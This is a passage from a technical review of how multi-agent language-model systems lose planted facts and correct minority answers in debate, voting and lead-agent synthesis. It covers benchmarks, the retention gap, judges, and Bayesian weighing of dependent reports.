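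The experiment cannot show whether a fact is more likely to be lost when it is in the minority. The tracer always started with one agent, so there is no comparison between a fact in one branch and the same fact in several. The tracer may instead have been lost because the combining agent had more text to condense. If competing inputs push a tracer out, more inputs should mean more loss, yet the score was barely correlated with the average number of inputs per agent (r = −0.073). This is only weak evidence against the minority explanation, because the average could not detect a difference between layouts. By the benchmark's own definitions, a chain, a tree and a converging layout with the same number of agents have the same number of links, and therefore the same average number of inputs per agent.

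An exact identifier is also an unusual finding, because a writer might reasonably leave out the label and keep the rule it stands for. The researchers checked the 47 synthesis losses for words in common with the tracer, found none, and concluded that the agents had dropped the tracers rather than paraphrased them. The check looks too strict to settle this. It found fragments such as "registry" in some outputs but counted no shared words, so it apparently treated each hyphenated identifier as a single word. By that measure, the sentence "keep raw data for 97 days" has no word in common with DATA-POLICY-RTN97DAYS-PII500MS, although it preserves part of the rule. The rule itself is missing in the two published examples, so those losses are genuine, but a few of the other 45 may be paraphrases.

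The four models are also small, and far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. The researchers argue that changing the model cannot fix the bottleneck, but judging by their own figures, it seems to help a great deal. Qwen's score in the converging layout (81.7%) was higher than GPT 4.1 mini's in the chain (75.9%). The layout accounted for 7% of the variation in Qwen's scores and 40% in Llama's. Qwen still lost the tracer on 16% of converging hops, five times its rate in chains, so a better model does not remove the problem, though the problem may be much smaller in a current lead agent.

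The benchmark does not test whether losing a tracer made the final result worse, so it gives no estimate of how often such losses matter to a user.

### Facts that agents never mention

Synthesis loss was the largest category in AgentCollabBench, but in discussions among equals, most of the loss happens before synthesis, because agents do not mention what they know. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested this with hidden profiles, a type of task psychologists developed for human groups. Every member receives the same shared facts, which favor a wrong option, and a piece of information that nobody else has. The group can identify the right option only by combining the unshared facts. Nobody tells the members that their information differs.

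In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. West City lies across a bridge, East Town lies beyond a tunnel, and North Hill has a driveway and walking trails. All four know that the hotels in West City are ready, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the trails to North Hill. One leader also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. None of these facts means much alone, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill.

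The benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 such tasks. The researchers wrote three, adapted five from studies of people, and selected the other 57 from 200 that GPT-4.1 generated. They selected tasks that GPT-4.1 usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only one agent's share. They ran 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, with ten discussions per task. On average, 30.1% of the agents chose correctly after discussion, while a single agent given every fact from the start chose correctly 80.7% of the time.

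The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1% after discussion and 98.1% when given all the facts. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower after discussion than with all the facts. Li and colleagues also tested 24 groups of four people on three of the tasks. After discussion, 38.5% of the participants chose correctly, compared with 60.4% of those who had all the facts. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% after discussion and 73.3% with all the facts.

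To find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, the researchers added each agent's full information to its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents could combine the facts once an agent had stated them. In a second test, an extra agent summarized the discussion so far after each round. This raised the scores only to 24.1% for GPT-4.1 and 71.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, since a summary cannot include facts that no agent has mentioned.

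The agents may have left out facts partly because the instructions asked for only one or two sentences per turn. An agent with seven shared facts and one unshared fact had to choose which to mention, without information about which one the others lacked. On the three tasks used for testing prompts, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised the score from 23.3% to 46.7%. Requiring each agent to contribute one or two facts and a reason against the leading option worked better still, and on the 18 tasks it raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 80.0%.

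Larger groups generally did worse, as the sampling model predicts. GPT-4.1 scored 51.4% in groups of three, 32.1% in groups of four, 18.0% in groups of five, 28.3% in groups of six and 2.3% in groups of seven. If the group needs every agent's unshared fact, all N facts must surface, which happens with probability pᴺ. A score of 51.4% with three agents implies a p of about 0.80, which would give 21% with seven agents, far above the observed 2.3%. This calculation is rough, because the larger groups had different tasks and only five per size, but independent chance doesn't seem to explain the whole drop.

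GPT-4.1's score rose from 10.8% after 5 rounds of discussion to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. Under the sampling model, extra rounds should never lower the score, because they can only add opportunities to mention a fact. Li and colleagues suggest that longer discussion reinforces a wrong consensus, but with only three tasks and wide margins of error, the fall could also be noise.

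HiddenBench agents are peers. Each reads every message and casts its own vote, and no agent assigns work or writes an answer for the rest. Because the study has no lead agent combining reports, its 30.1% figure does not estimate how often a research system fails. The study is more relevant to subagents. A subagent writing a short report also has to guess which of its facts the others lack, and it usually cannot see their reports to check. However, it has more room than two sentences, and its brief may specify what to look for.

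### When a coordinator has to ask

*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup closer to a lead agent with subagents. In its main comparison, a coordinator chose which participant to question next, read each reply, and made the final decision after 15 replies. This resembled an interview more than a research project, because the participants had their evidence from the start and did not go out to investigate.

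The problems came from 12 collections of real material, including contracts, company filings, medical papers and software code. For each problem, the researchers looked for a minimal set of key facts that together settle the answer. They removed candidate facts one at a time and kept those whose absence left the answer unsupported or unresolved. As a check, another model reviewed 40 of the problems and agreed that a fact was necessary in 129 of 134 cases.

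Eight models then tried the problems in three conditions. In the first, one model received all the key facts. In the second, each participant received one key fact, and the coordinator had to collect them. In the third, each participant had to find its fact in source documents. Success fell by 22.9 percentage points from the first condition to the second, and by another 19.9 points from the second to the third. With the 12 collections weighted equally, average success rates were about 63%, 41% and 21%.

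The first drop differs from the retention gap, which concerns answers that at least one agent had already reached. TeamGym was designed so that no participant had enough evidence to reach the answer alone. The drop also combines several kinds of failure. The coordinator may ask the wrong question, the participant may leave something out, or the coordinator may receive everything and still decide wrongly.

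The size of the drop varied widely between models. On a set of questions about civil-rights lawsuits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 93.1% to 24.1% when the researchers divided the facts, while GPT-5.5 fell only from 100% to 93.1%. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the facts, which gave it an advantage in that condition but does not explain why it did so well with the facts divided. As in AgentCollabBench, an average over several models would overstate the problem for the strongest one.

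One cause of upstream loss was the coordinator's own questions. Park and colleagues used 59 finance problems and two Qwen3 models to compare the coordinator with a simpler procedure in which participants took turns responding to the whole problem. Taking turns scored 17.8 points higher when each participant had one key fact, and 31.4 points higher when one participant had most of the facts. Under the coordinator, 99.2% of the needed participants spoke, but they gave narrow answers because it asked narrow questions.

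To test this explanation, the researchers reran the coordinator's discussions with the same participants speaking in the same order. With the original questions, concentrating the facts increased the coordinator's disadvantage by 15.5 points. When they added the topics of the participant's key facts to each question and an instruction to report on every topic, the increase fell to 5.9 points. When they replaced the question with a plain invitation to contribute, there was no increase. A lead agent that asks a subagent only whether a supplier appears in the register may never find out that the supplier's certificate lapsed, even if the subagent has read the date.

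The limit on reply length also mattered. On 53 legal problems, GPT-5.5 succeeded 55.3% of the time when each message could contain 32 tokens, and 78.6% when it could contain 128. Doubling the limit to 256 brought no further gain. Since 128 tokens is only about a paragraph, a short report may be enough for this kind of evidence, as long as it can run longer than a sentence or two.

### Evidence that arrives and does not count

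HiddenBench agents combined their facts almost perfectly once every fact was in the discussion, but AgentCollabBench agents often dropped a tracer that was in their input. The amount of other material may explain the difference. A HiddenBench agent with all the information had about a dozen short facts, all relevant to one multiple-choice question, while an AgentCollabBench agent had several long pieces of work and had to produce another.

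TeamGym includes a direct test of how other messages affect a decision. The researchers used 44 tax problems and pooled results from two Qwen3 models and GPT-5.5. One participant held most of the key facts, and some held none. All the participants replied at once, and a separate model read the replies and decided, much as a lead agent reads finished reports. The participants with key facts received them directly. Those without key facts had nothing else to read in one version, while in the other they had source documents, which gave them plenty to write about.

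The researchers then froze all the replies and changed only what the deciding model read:

| Participants without key facts | All replies | Only replies from participants with key facts |
|---|---|---|
| Had no source documents | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| Had source documents | 21.2% | 68.9% |

When those participants had documents, removing their replies more than tripled the success rate. The replies containing the key evidence were identical before and after the removal, so the loss happened when the deciding model read them. This is stronger evidence of a failure at the combining step than the comparison of layouts in AgentCollabBench, because only the other replies changed. The experiment measures whether the decision was right, so it does not show whether the deciding model overlooked the key facts or considered them and was misled. It also does not show whether the extra replies distracted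 the model, contradicted the evidence or made the text too long.

A second test suggests that deciding models often fail to connect facts they have already received. Park and colleagues took discussions in which each participant had one key fact, and added correct inferences drawn from the participants' evidence. They added no new key facts and excluded any sentence that directly stated the final answer. When the model that held the discussion also made the decision, success rose by 14.6 points for Qwen3-32B and 17.7 points for Qwen3-235B. When GPT-5.5 decided instead, the gains were smaller, at 5.7 and 8.2 points, but even this stronger model had missed some conclusions that the evidence supported.

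A lead agent can therefore overlook a correct report because of what the other reports contain, even if none of them directly contradicts it. Cutting the irrelevant reports would help, but the researchers could do that only because they knew which participants held the key facts. A lead agent has to guess which reports are relevant, and if it judges by whether they agree with each other, it may cut the only one with the decisive fact.

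## Correct answers that an agent reaches and the system does not report

Experiments with planted facts follow one piece of information at a time. Whole answers are easier to study at scale, because a benchmark with an answer key lets researchers compare each agent's answer with the system's final one.

Oracle accuracy is the share of questions on which at least one agent produced the correct answer. The name refers to an imaginary oracle that always picks the correct answer if any agent produced one. The retention gap is oracle accuracy minus the accuracy of the answers the system reports. Suppose three agents answer ten questions, and at least one agent is right on eight of them, but the system reports the correct answer on only six of those eight. Oracle accuracy is 80%, reported accuracy is 60%, and the retention gap is 20 percentage points. No agent was right on the other two questions,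 so choosing better among their answers would not have helped.

The gap is a net figure, because a debate or a lead agent can produce a correct answer that no agent had at first, and each such answer offsets one that the system lost. A vote cannot do this, since it only selects from the answers it receives. Luck widens the gap: if ten agents guess independently at random on a question with four options, at least one is right 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

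In most of these studies, all the agents answer the same question, and a vote or a judge model picks one answer. A lead agent usually has a harder task, because its subagents investigate different parts of a question and it has to write the answer itself. Of the methods in these studies, a judge that reads the agents' reasoning is the most similar to a lead agent.

### How large the gap is

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, measured the gap on 2,450 questions from MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions. They ran four procedures three times each, always with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

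| Procedure | What determines the answer | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its own answer | 39.88% | 1.00× |
| Five agents working alone | Majority vote | 41.06% | 4.96× |
| Open committee of five | One round of revision after reading the others' answers, then a judge | 42.20% | 10.73× |
| Evidence board | A judge that reads five agents' pooled evidence without their names or vote counts | 41.89% | 6.07× |

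For the three procedures with several agents, the retention gap was between 13.13 and 14.38 points. Oracle accuracy was therefore about 55%. On the other 45% of questions, none of the first answers was correct, so the agents failed to find the correct answer about three times as often as the system lost it.

The committee and the board did worst on questions where the most popular answer was wrong and fewer agents had reached the correct one. On these questions, the committee reported the popular wrong answer 73.25% of the time and the board 59.61%. Hiding the vote counts may have helped, but a judge that couldn't see them still usually chose the popular wrong answer. When several agents make the same mistake, the evidence for it probably takes up more of the board, and a judge running on the same model may accept that mistake too.

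More discussion did not close the gap. In a separate test of four communication layouts, including one where every message passed through a central agent, more than 90% of discussions met the stopping rule after one round. Ji and colleagues then made all the discussions continue for six rounds. The longer discussions used 33 to 49 times as many tokens as a single agent and did not consistently improve accuracy.

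The gap varies much more between models and tasks than these medical results suggest. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had teams of ten identical agents debate and then vote. They used three small models and two benchmarks, GSM-Hard (math problems with unusually large numbers) and MMLU-Hard (difficult multiple-choice questions).

| Benchmark | Model | Oracle accuracy | Accuracy after debate and vote | Retention gap (points) |
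|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 58.8% | 5.7 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.0% | 20.7% | 32.3 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 39.3% | 9.3 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 60.7% | 13.7 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 81.0% | 62.0% | 19.0 |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 45.0% | 24.3 |

Lucky guesses probably account for part of the gap on MMLU-Hard, where each question has four options. They are much less likely on GSM-Hard, where the answer can be any whole number, so most of Ministral's 32.3-point gap there is a real loss.

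Much of that loss happened during the debate, before the vote. A Ministral agent with the correct answer abandoned it 70.0% of the time after reading the other agents' reasoning. When ten Ministral agents revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, the vote was correct on 48.3% of the problems, compared with 20.7% after debate. Revising alone scored higher than debating in all six comparisons, although the difference for Llama was not statistically significant. Subagents that report only to a lead agent avoid this loss because they never read each other's answers.

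### When following the majority is sound

A large retention gap might seem like a reason to trust minorities more, but most minority answers are wrong. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, gave 1,754 questions from six benchmarks to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The three models answered separately, debated for two rounds and then voted. They split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the lone model was right in 175 of those splits (25.5%). Multiplying the two shares gives

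0.391 × 0.255 ≈ 0.10,

so on about 10 questions in every 100, the vote rejected a correct answer. This is the retention gap between the vote's accuracy of 74.3% and the oracle accuracy of 84.3%.

The lone model was wrong in the other 511 splits, about three-quarters of all splits. The researchers calculated that always siding with it would have corrected 175 answers but made 511 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy by 19.16 percentage points.

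The theoretical case for following the majority comes from the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose there are two possible answers and each agent is right with probability p, independently of the others. If the majority leads by m votes, the probability that it is right is

pᵐ ÷ (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ).

With p = 0.8, a two-to-one majority is right 80% of the time, and a unanimous vote of three is right 98.5% of the time. Reliability depends only on the margin, so a five-to-four majority is no more reliable than a two-to-one majority.

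The formula assumes that the agents err independently, which fails if, for example, their reports share a source. It also assumes that they are equally reliable. In the example of the lapsed certificate, let us say (with invented numbers) that each of the three sources behind "certified" is right 75% of the time and the official register is right 99% of the time. If the sources are independent and both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, the odds from the three reports are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1 for "certified", and the odds from the register are 99 to 1 for "lapsed". The probability that the certificate has lapsed is then 99 ÷ (99 + 27), or about 79%, despite the three-to-one majority for "certified".

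A lead agent should follow the majority when its subagents have answered the same question with similar evidence and their mistakes are independent. When the subagents had different assignments, the number of matching reports is a poor guide to which answer is correct.

### Why a judge can make things worse

He et al. tested whether GPT-4o could improve on the majority vote by reading the complete debates and overruling the vote when the minority's case was stronger. It overruled the majority 164 times. By the researchers' count, 70 of these decisions were right and 94 were wrong, a net loss of 24 answers, or 1.37% of the 1,754 questions.

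The judge got some useful information from the debates. It sided with the minority in 40.0% of the splits where the minority was right and in 18.4% of those where it was wrong, so it was about 2.2 times as likely to side with a correct minority as with a wrong one. But wrong minorities were 2.9 times as common as correct ones (511 to 175), so the judge still spoiled more answers than it rescued. To break even, the ratio of 2.2 would have had to be at least 2.9.

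He and colleagues attribute the loss to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debating models. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the judge overruled the majority too readily given how rarely minorities are right.

Their own remedy, Minority Sentinel, is a small statistical classifier that decides when to overrule the vote. It uses 22 features of each debate, such as whether the minority kept its position and how often other agents endorsed its reasoning. GPT-4o supplies eight of the features, including a score for the quality of each side's reasoning. The classifier overruled the majority 48 times, 39 of them correctly and 9 wrongly, which raised accuracy by 1.71 points. It missed 136 of the 175 correct minority answers, but it was more useful than the judge because it overruled the vote much less often. The gain is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers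 chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they then scored. With one threshold for all six benchmarks, the best gain was 1.08 points.

How often the minority was right also depended on the task. The lone model was right in 47.0% of the splits on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, but in only 14.0% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. A fixed rule about how much to trust minorities would therefore suit some tasks much better than others.

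The 1.37% loss may be an overestimate. The researchers treat the majority as right in all 511 splits where the minority was wrong, but both sides can be wrong when a question has more than two possible answers. Overruling the majority then replaces one wrong answer with another and does not change accuracy. If at least 24 of the judge's 94 wrong decisions were of this kind, the judge did not lower accuracy.

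### When a judge rescues an outnumbered answer

Judges did much better in another experiment by Ji and colleagues, which involved no debate. The researchers generated many answers, each with its reasoning, to 16,278 questions from five benchmarks and drew groups of eight. A judge ranked the reasoning in each group without seeing which answer each candidate had chosen or how many had chosen it. Because the candidates and rankings stayed the same, the researchers could compare different ways of turning them into one answer.

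A majority vote was right 63.82% of the time, and taking the judge's top candidate was right 69.04% of the time. The best results, 70.82% to 70.95%, came from combining the two. Each candidate received a weight of

(8 − i)ᵗ,

where i is its place in the ranking, counting from 0, and t sets how much the ranking matters. The answer with the largest total weight won. With t = 0, all weights are equal and the result is an ordinary vote. With t = 2, the weights are 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. If two candidates gave the correct answer and the judge ranked them first and second, they had 113 points and beat six candidates with the same wrong answer, who had 91. If the judge ranked them first and third, they lost by 100 to 104. The best range was t = 2 to 4.

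The benefit of taking the judge's top candidate depended on the share of a question's generated answers that were correct. Accuracy rose by 6.02 points where that share was below 12.5%, and by 7.87 points where it was between 12.5% and 62.5%. Accuracy fell by 3.22 points where the share was above 62.5%, because the vote was already reliable and the judge sometimes chose a different answer.

The judge did worst when correct answers were rarest, ranking wrong reasoning above correct reasoning more than half the time. Its top choice still beat the vote on these questions because a vote almost always fails when so few answers are correct, so the judge had few correct results to overturn.

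The judge's advantage also depended on the number of candidates. With two, its top choice beat the vote by 13.52 points, but with 16 it trailed by 0.34 points, which is within the margin of error. This is encouraging because lead agents often have only a few reports to read. However, the prompts had asked the model to consider a different option each time it answered, so correct minority answers may have been more common than they would be in ordinary use.

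A judge that rescues a correct minority answer may have recognized it as correct without weighing the reasoning. Ji and colleagues tested this on 713 groups in which correct answers were outnumbered. They measured how often the judge ranked a correct candidate above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The judge scored 0.684 when it saw both the reasoning and the answers, and 0.654 when it saw only the answers, so most of its ability to pick out correct candidates did not depend on the reasoning. When the researchers attached each candidate's reasoning to a different candidate's answer, the score fell to 0.482, so the reasoning did affect the judge's rankings.

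### Comparing arguments where they diverge

A judge may do better if it reads only the part of the reasoning where the agents begin to disagree. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system built on this idea. It divides each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar meanings, producing a tree that branches where the agents diverge. At each fork, an auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the better-supported branch. The researchers trained the auditor on pairs of correct and incorrect branches, balanced so that a branch's popularity did not reliably indicate whether it was correct.

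The researchers kept the agents' answers fixed and changed only how the system chose among them. They tested questions where the majority was right separately from those where only a minority was. GSM8K contains school math problems, and AMC contains problems from math competitions.

| Method of choosing | Majority right, GSM8K | Majority right, AMC | Only a minority right, GSM8K | Only a minority right, AMC |
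|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge reading all the reasoning | 89.60% | 83.33% | 6.70% | 72.73% |
| Model solving the problem again | 76.87% | 75.00% | 34.65% | 3.64% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.28% | 91.67% | 65.35% | 81.82% |

The vote scores 100% and 0% because the researchers divided the questions by whether the majority was correct. On GSM8K, the auditor recovered almost two thirds of the correct minority answers and lost 2.72% of the correct majority answers. At those rates, it improves accuracy over the vote if there is at least one question with a correct minority for every 24 with a correct majority. The ordinary judge would need more questions with correct minorities than with correct majorities, which is very unlikely in practice. Any of these rates may not hold on other tasks, since the judge's rate changed from 6.70% to 72.73% between the two benchmarks.

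Yang and colleagues also tested questions closer to research, using three agents that answered independently. On MuSiQue, where each answer requires connecting several facts, a majority vote was right only 29.79% of the time. In 83.1% of its errors, no agent had the correct answer. The other 16.9% were recoverable, meaning that at least one agent had it. Since the vote was wrong on 70.21% of the questions, the retention gap was

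0.7021 × 0.169 ≈ 11.9 points.

In 76.2% of the errors on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, no agent was right, and the gap was about 9.6 points. In some of the recoverable errors, all three agents probably gave different answers, so a majority did not necessarily outvote the correct one.

The published percentages also make it possible to estimate how many answers each method rescued and spoiled. The figures below are percentage points of all questions:

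| Benchmark | Method | Rescued | Spoiled | Net change from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Judge reading all the reasoning | 6.1 | 5.4 | +0.7 |
| MuSiQue | AgentAuditor without training | 5.1 | 2.6 | +2.5 |
| MuSiQue | AgentAuditor with training | 7.7 | 3.3 | +4.4 |
| TriviaQA | Judge reading all the reasoning | 5.1 | 6.4 | −1.3 |
| TriviaQA | AgentAuditor without training | 3.5 | 2.4 | +1.1 |
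| TriviaQA | AgentAuditor with training | 4.6 | 1.1 | +3.5 |

On TriviaQA, the ordinary judge corrected more wrong answers than the trained auditor, but it also replaced about six times as many correct answers with wrong ones. Counting only the corrections would have made the judge look better.

On MuSiQue, the trained auditor reached a correct answer in only 25.8% of the cases where it departed from the vote. Accuracy still rose by 4.4 points, because most of its other departures replaced one wrong answer with another. The calculation that gave GPT-4o a loss of 1.37% would have counted each of these harmless changes against the auditor.

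### How layers can reverse a majority

A system that combines reports in several stages can also lose the majority answer. Suppose nine subagents, split into three branches that each have a branch lead, must choose between answers A and B. The first two branches each vote 2–1 for A, and the third votes 3–0 for B, so B leads five votes to four overall. But if each branch lead passes up only its branch's verdict, the lead agent receives two verdicts for A and one for B. If it follows the majority of the branches, it picks A, even if no branch lead has misread or omitted a report.

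Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate how often this happens in a mathematical model with the same arrangement but no language model. Nine workers can vote in 2⁹ = 512 ways, and passing up only each branch's verdict changes the result in 54 of them. In all 54, as in the example, two branches narrowly favor one answer and the third unanimously favors the other.

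Accurate workers produce this pattern less often than random votes would. If each worker is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the result changes in about 1.8% of cases. About one in five of these changes corrects a wrong overall majority, but the error rate still rises from 1.96% to 3.02%.

If each branch lead passes up its vote count, the lead agent can always work out the overall majority. The lead agent still receives three messages instead of nine, and each count takes only two bits instead of one. In Krishnamaneni and Kurni's model, the system therefore loses the majority only because the branches' messages omit how close their votes were.

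Branch leads in a research system write prose reports, which can also omit disagreement among subagents. If one lead reports "the branch concludes A" after a vote of 2–1 and another uses the same words after a vote of 3–0, the lead agent cannot tell which branch was split. Including the count would show that a subagent disagreed, but not why. If the dissenting subagent had read the official register, the lead agent would also need its evidence.

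### Combiners that weigh reasons

A system can preserve more of the evidence by not summarizing it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows*, note that summaries of separate branches may omit details that matter for the final judgment. As a model writes, it stores internal numerical data about each token in a KV cache. In their system, Parallel-Synthesis, the combining model reads these caches directly instead of the agents' text. The researchers trained it partly by having it learn from a model that combined ordinary text.

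Parallel-Synthesis matched or beat synthesis from text on seven of nine datasets and came close on the other two. The datasets included math, science questions and diagnosing database faults. Parallel-Synthesis also treats every agent's output as starting at the same position, which may reduce the effect of the order in which reports arrive.

These results are fairly good evidence that a model can combine several lines of reasoning without a written summary of each. They are weaker evidence that it preserves minority findings. The system is partly trained to imitate ordinary text synthesis, so it may learn to omit the same findings that text synthesis does. The caches also cover only each agent's output, so a fact that an agent read but didn't include may still be lost.

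Training can also target the combining step. In *How to Train a Leader*, Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025) trained a lead agent to answer problems using solutions from three other agents, which they left untrained. All four models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The leader received the problem and one solution from each agent, wrote out its reasoning and gave an answer. The researchers rewarded it for a correct answer and, to a smaller degree, for using the right format, but not for agreeing with the other agents.

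The researchers removed training problems on which at least 75% of the agents' solutions were correct, so the leader was trained mainly on problems where copying a typical solution was a poor strategy. The researchers report substantial gains over both single-agent and multi-agent baselines on BIG-Bench Hard, MATH and MMLU, three sets of reasoning and knowledge questions.

This result comes from a lead agent's synthesis, unlike the votes and most of the debates above, and it suggests that training can make a lead agent better at using conflicting reports. But the lead agent also improved when it worked alone, so part of the gain comes from solving problems better. Overall accuracy does not separate the two effects. The clearest test would be to score questions where only a minority of the agents were right separately, as Yang and colleagues did.

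The leader can also influence the agents whose answers it combines. After each round, the system sends them the leader's answer, and they revise their solutions before the leader reads them again. If the leader wrongly rejects a lone correct answer in the first round, the agent that gave it may abandon it in the next. The retention gap therefore depends on which rounds' answers the researchers count. If they count only the final round, they miss the abandoned answer and classify the question as one that no agent could answer.

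## How a lead agent treats reports that contradict its first hypothesis

A lead agent often leans toward one answer before it has read every report. The user's question may suggest an answer, or the first reports may agree on one. If the lead agent keeps that answer after reading a contrary report, it may be biased, or it may have correctly judged the report too weak to change the answer. Bayes' rule helps to tell these cases apart because it gives how much a report should change the answer's probability.

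### How far one report should move the answer

The rule is easiest to apply to odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A report's likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving it if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the hypothesis is false. The report supports the hypothesis if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1.

In the lapsed certificate example, now with new invented numbers, the lead agent starts at 80% for "certified", or odds of 4 to 1. It then reads the report from the official register, which is ten times as likely if the certificate has lapsed as if it is valid. The odds fall to 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 to 1, and the probability of "certified" falls to 0.4 ÷ 1.4 = 29%. The lead agent should now think the certificate has probably lapsed.

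Whether the lead agent should keep its hypothesis depends heavily on how confident it had reason to be at the start. If it had good reason to start at 98%, or 49 to 1, the same report would lower its confidence in "certified" only to 83%, and keeping the hypothesis would be correct. A single transcript in which a lead agent sticks to its first answer is therefore weak evidence of bias. Experiments avoid this problem by varying the starting hypothesis while keeping the evidence the same.

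Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the part of an agent system that assigns work and combines results should follow this rule, even if the language models themselves do not. In one of their examples, several agents investigate an outage that could have come from a memory leak, a race condition (a fault that depends on timing) or a change in another company's software. A controller keeps a probability for each cause and updates it after every message:

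new probability of h ∝ old probability of h × p(message | h)ᵅ.

Here h is a hypothesis, p(message | h) is the probability of the message if h is true, and α is a weight for the reliability of the agent that sent it. The message has its full effect when α = 1 and almost none as α approaches 0. If the subagent that read the register had a weight of 0.5, its ratio of 10 would shrink to √10, or about 3.2, and the probability of "certified" would be 56%. A lead agent can therefore be justified in discounting a report, but Papamarkou and colleagues would base the weight on the reporting agent's record on past tasks, not on whether the report agrees with the current hypothesis.

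The best decision also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If accepting an uncertified supplier would cost the buyer nine times as much as rejecting a certified one, the buyer should accept only if the probability that the supplier is certified is above 90%. A contrary report that lowers this probability from 98% to 83% would then reverse the decision, even though the supplier is still probably certified. The lead agent therefore has good reason to mention a contrary report even when its first hypothesis is still the most likely.

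The paper presents an argument but no experiment. Its authors concede that ordinary prompting works well for short or low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that it suffers from lacking explicit probabilities. The likelihood of a free-text report is also hard to estimate. They suggest learning it from past tasks with known outcomes, but a research system often gets no feedback on whether its answer was right. For judging lead agents, the rule is most useful for checking the direction and rough size of a change.

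### Several reports from one page

Suppose the other three subagents now report that the supplier is certified, that each report has a likelihood ratio of 2, and that all three subagents took the claim from the same page.

| Reports counted | Odds for "certified" | Probability of "certified" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The register | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |
| The register, and the three supporting reports as one | 0.8 to 1 | 44% |
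| The register, and the three supporting reports separately | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |

Multiplying the ratios assumes that each report adds new evidence. Once one subagent has reported what the page claims, the other two would repeat the claim whether or not the certificate was valid, so their reports have a ratio of 1. Giving them a ratio of 2 each multiplies the odds by an extra factor of 4, which turns "probably lapsed" into "probably certified". Even counting the page only twice would raise the probability of "certified" to 62%.

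If the three reports had come from independent sources, 76% would be the right figure. The lead agent therefore needs to know where each report came from, not just how many reports support each conclusion. The case for following a majority also depends on the sources being independent.

Papamarkou and colleagues warn that a controller becomes overconfident if it treats dependent outputs as independent. One remedy in their framework is to lower the weights. With α = 1/3 for each supporting report, the three together have a ratio of 2, which gives the correct 44%. But if the reports were independent, the same weights would still give 44%, when the answer should be 76%. The paper lists how to pool dependent evidence as an open research problem.

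Dependence between reports is easiest to detect when they share a web page. Argus counts each page once, but this would not help if two pages had copied the same press release, or if several subagents running on one model had made the same mistake.

The lead agent can also create the dependence through its briefs. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) defines confirmation bias in a language model as a systematic tendency to amplify the assumptions in a user's prompt, even when they are wrong. For a subagent, the brief takes the place of the user's prompt. If three briefs say "confirm that the supplier is certified", all three subagents may repeat the lead agent's hypothesis as a finding. This is an inference from how models respond to users, and the paper did not test lead agents.

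### Failing to look for contrary evidence

Bayes' rule also shows which evidence is worth looking for. If a result is equally likely under both hypotheses, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it doesn't change the odds. For example, looking up the supplier in a directory that copies suppliers' own claims is a poor test, since the directory would list the certificate either way.

Language models often choose poor tests of this kind. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a task that psychologists designed to study confirmation bias in people. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes other triples, learns whether each one fits, and tries to guess the rule. Suppose the numbers are 2, 4, 6 and the model's hypothesis is "even numbers that go up by two", while the real rule is "any increasing numbers". Proposing 8, 10, 12 can't expose the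 mistake because it fits both rules, but proposing 1, 2, 3 would, because it fits only the real one.

The models often proposed triples that fit their hypothesis when they should have tried to disprove it. Prompts adapted from interventions for people reduced this tendency and raised the average rate of discovering the rule from 42% to 56%. This suggests that the models failed partly because they chose poor tests, and that they could choose better ones when told to.

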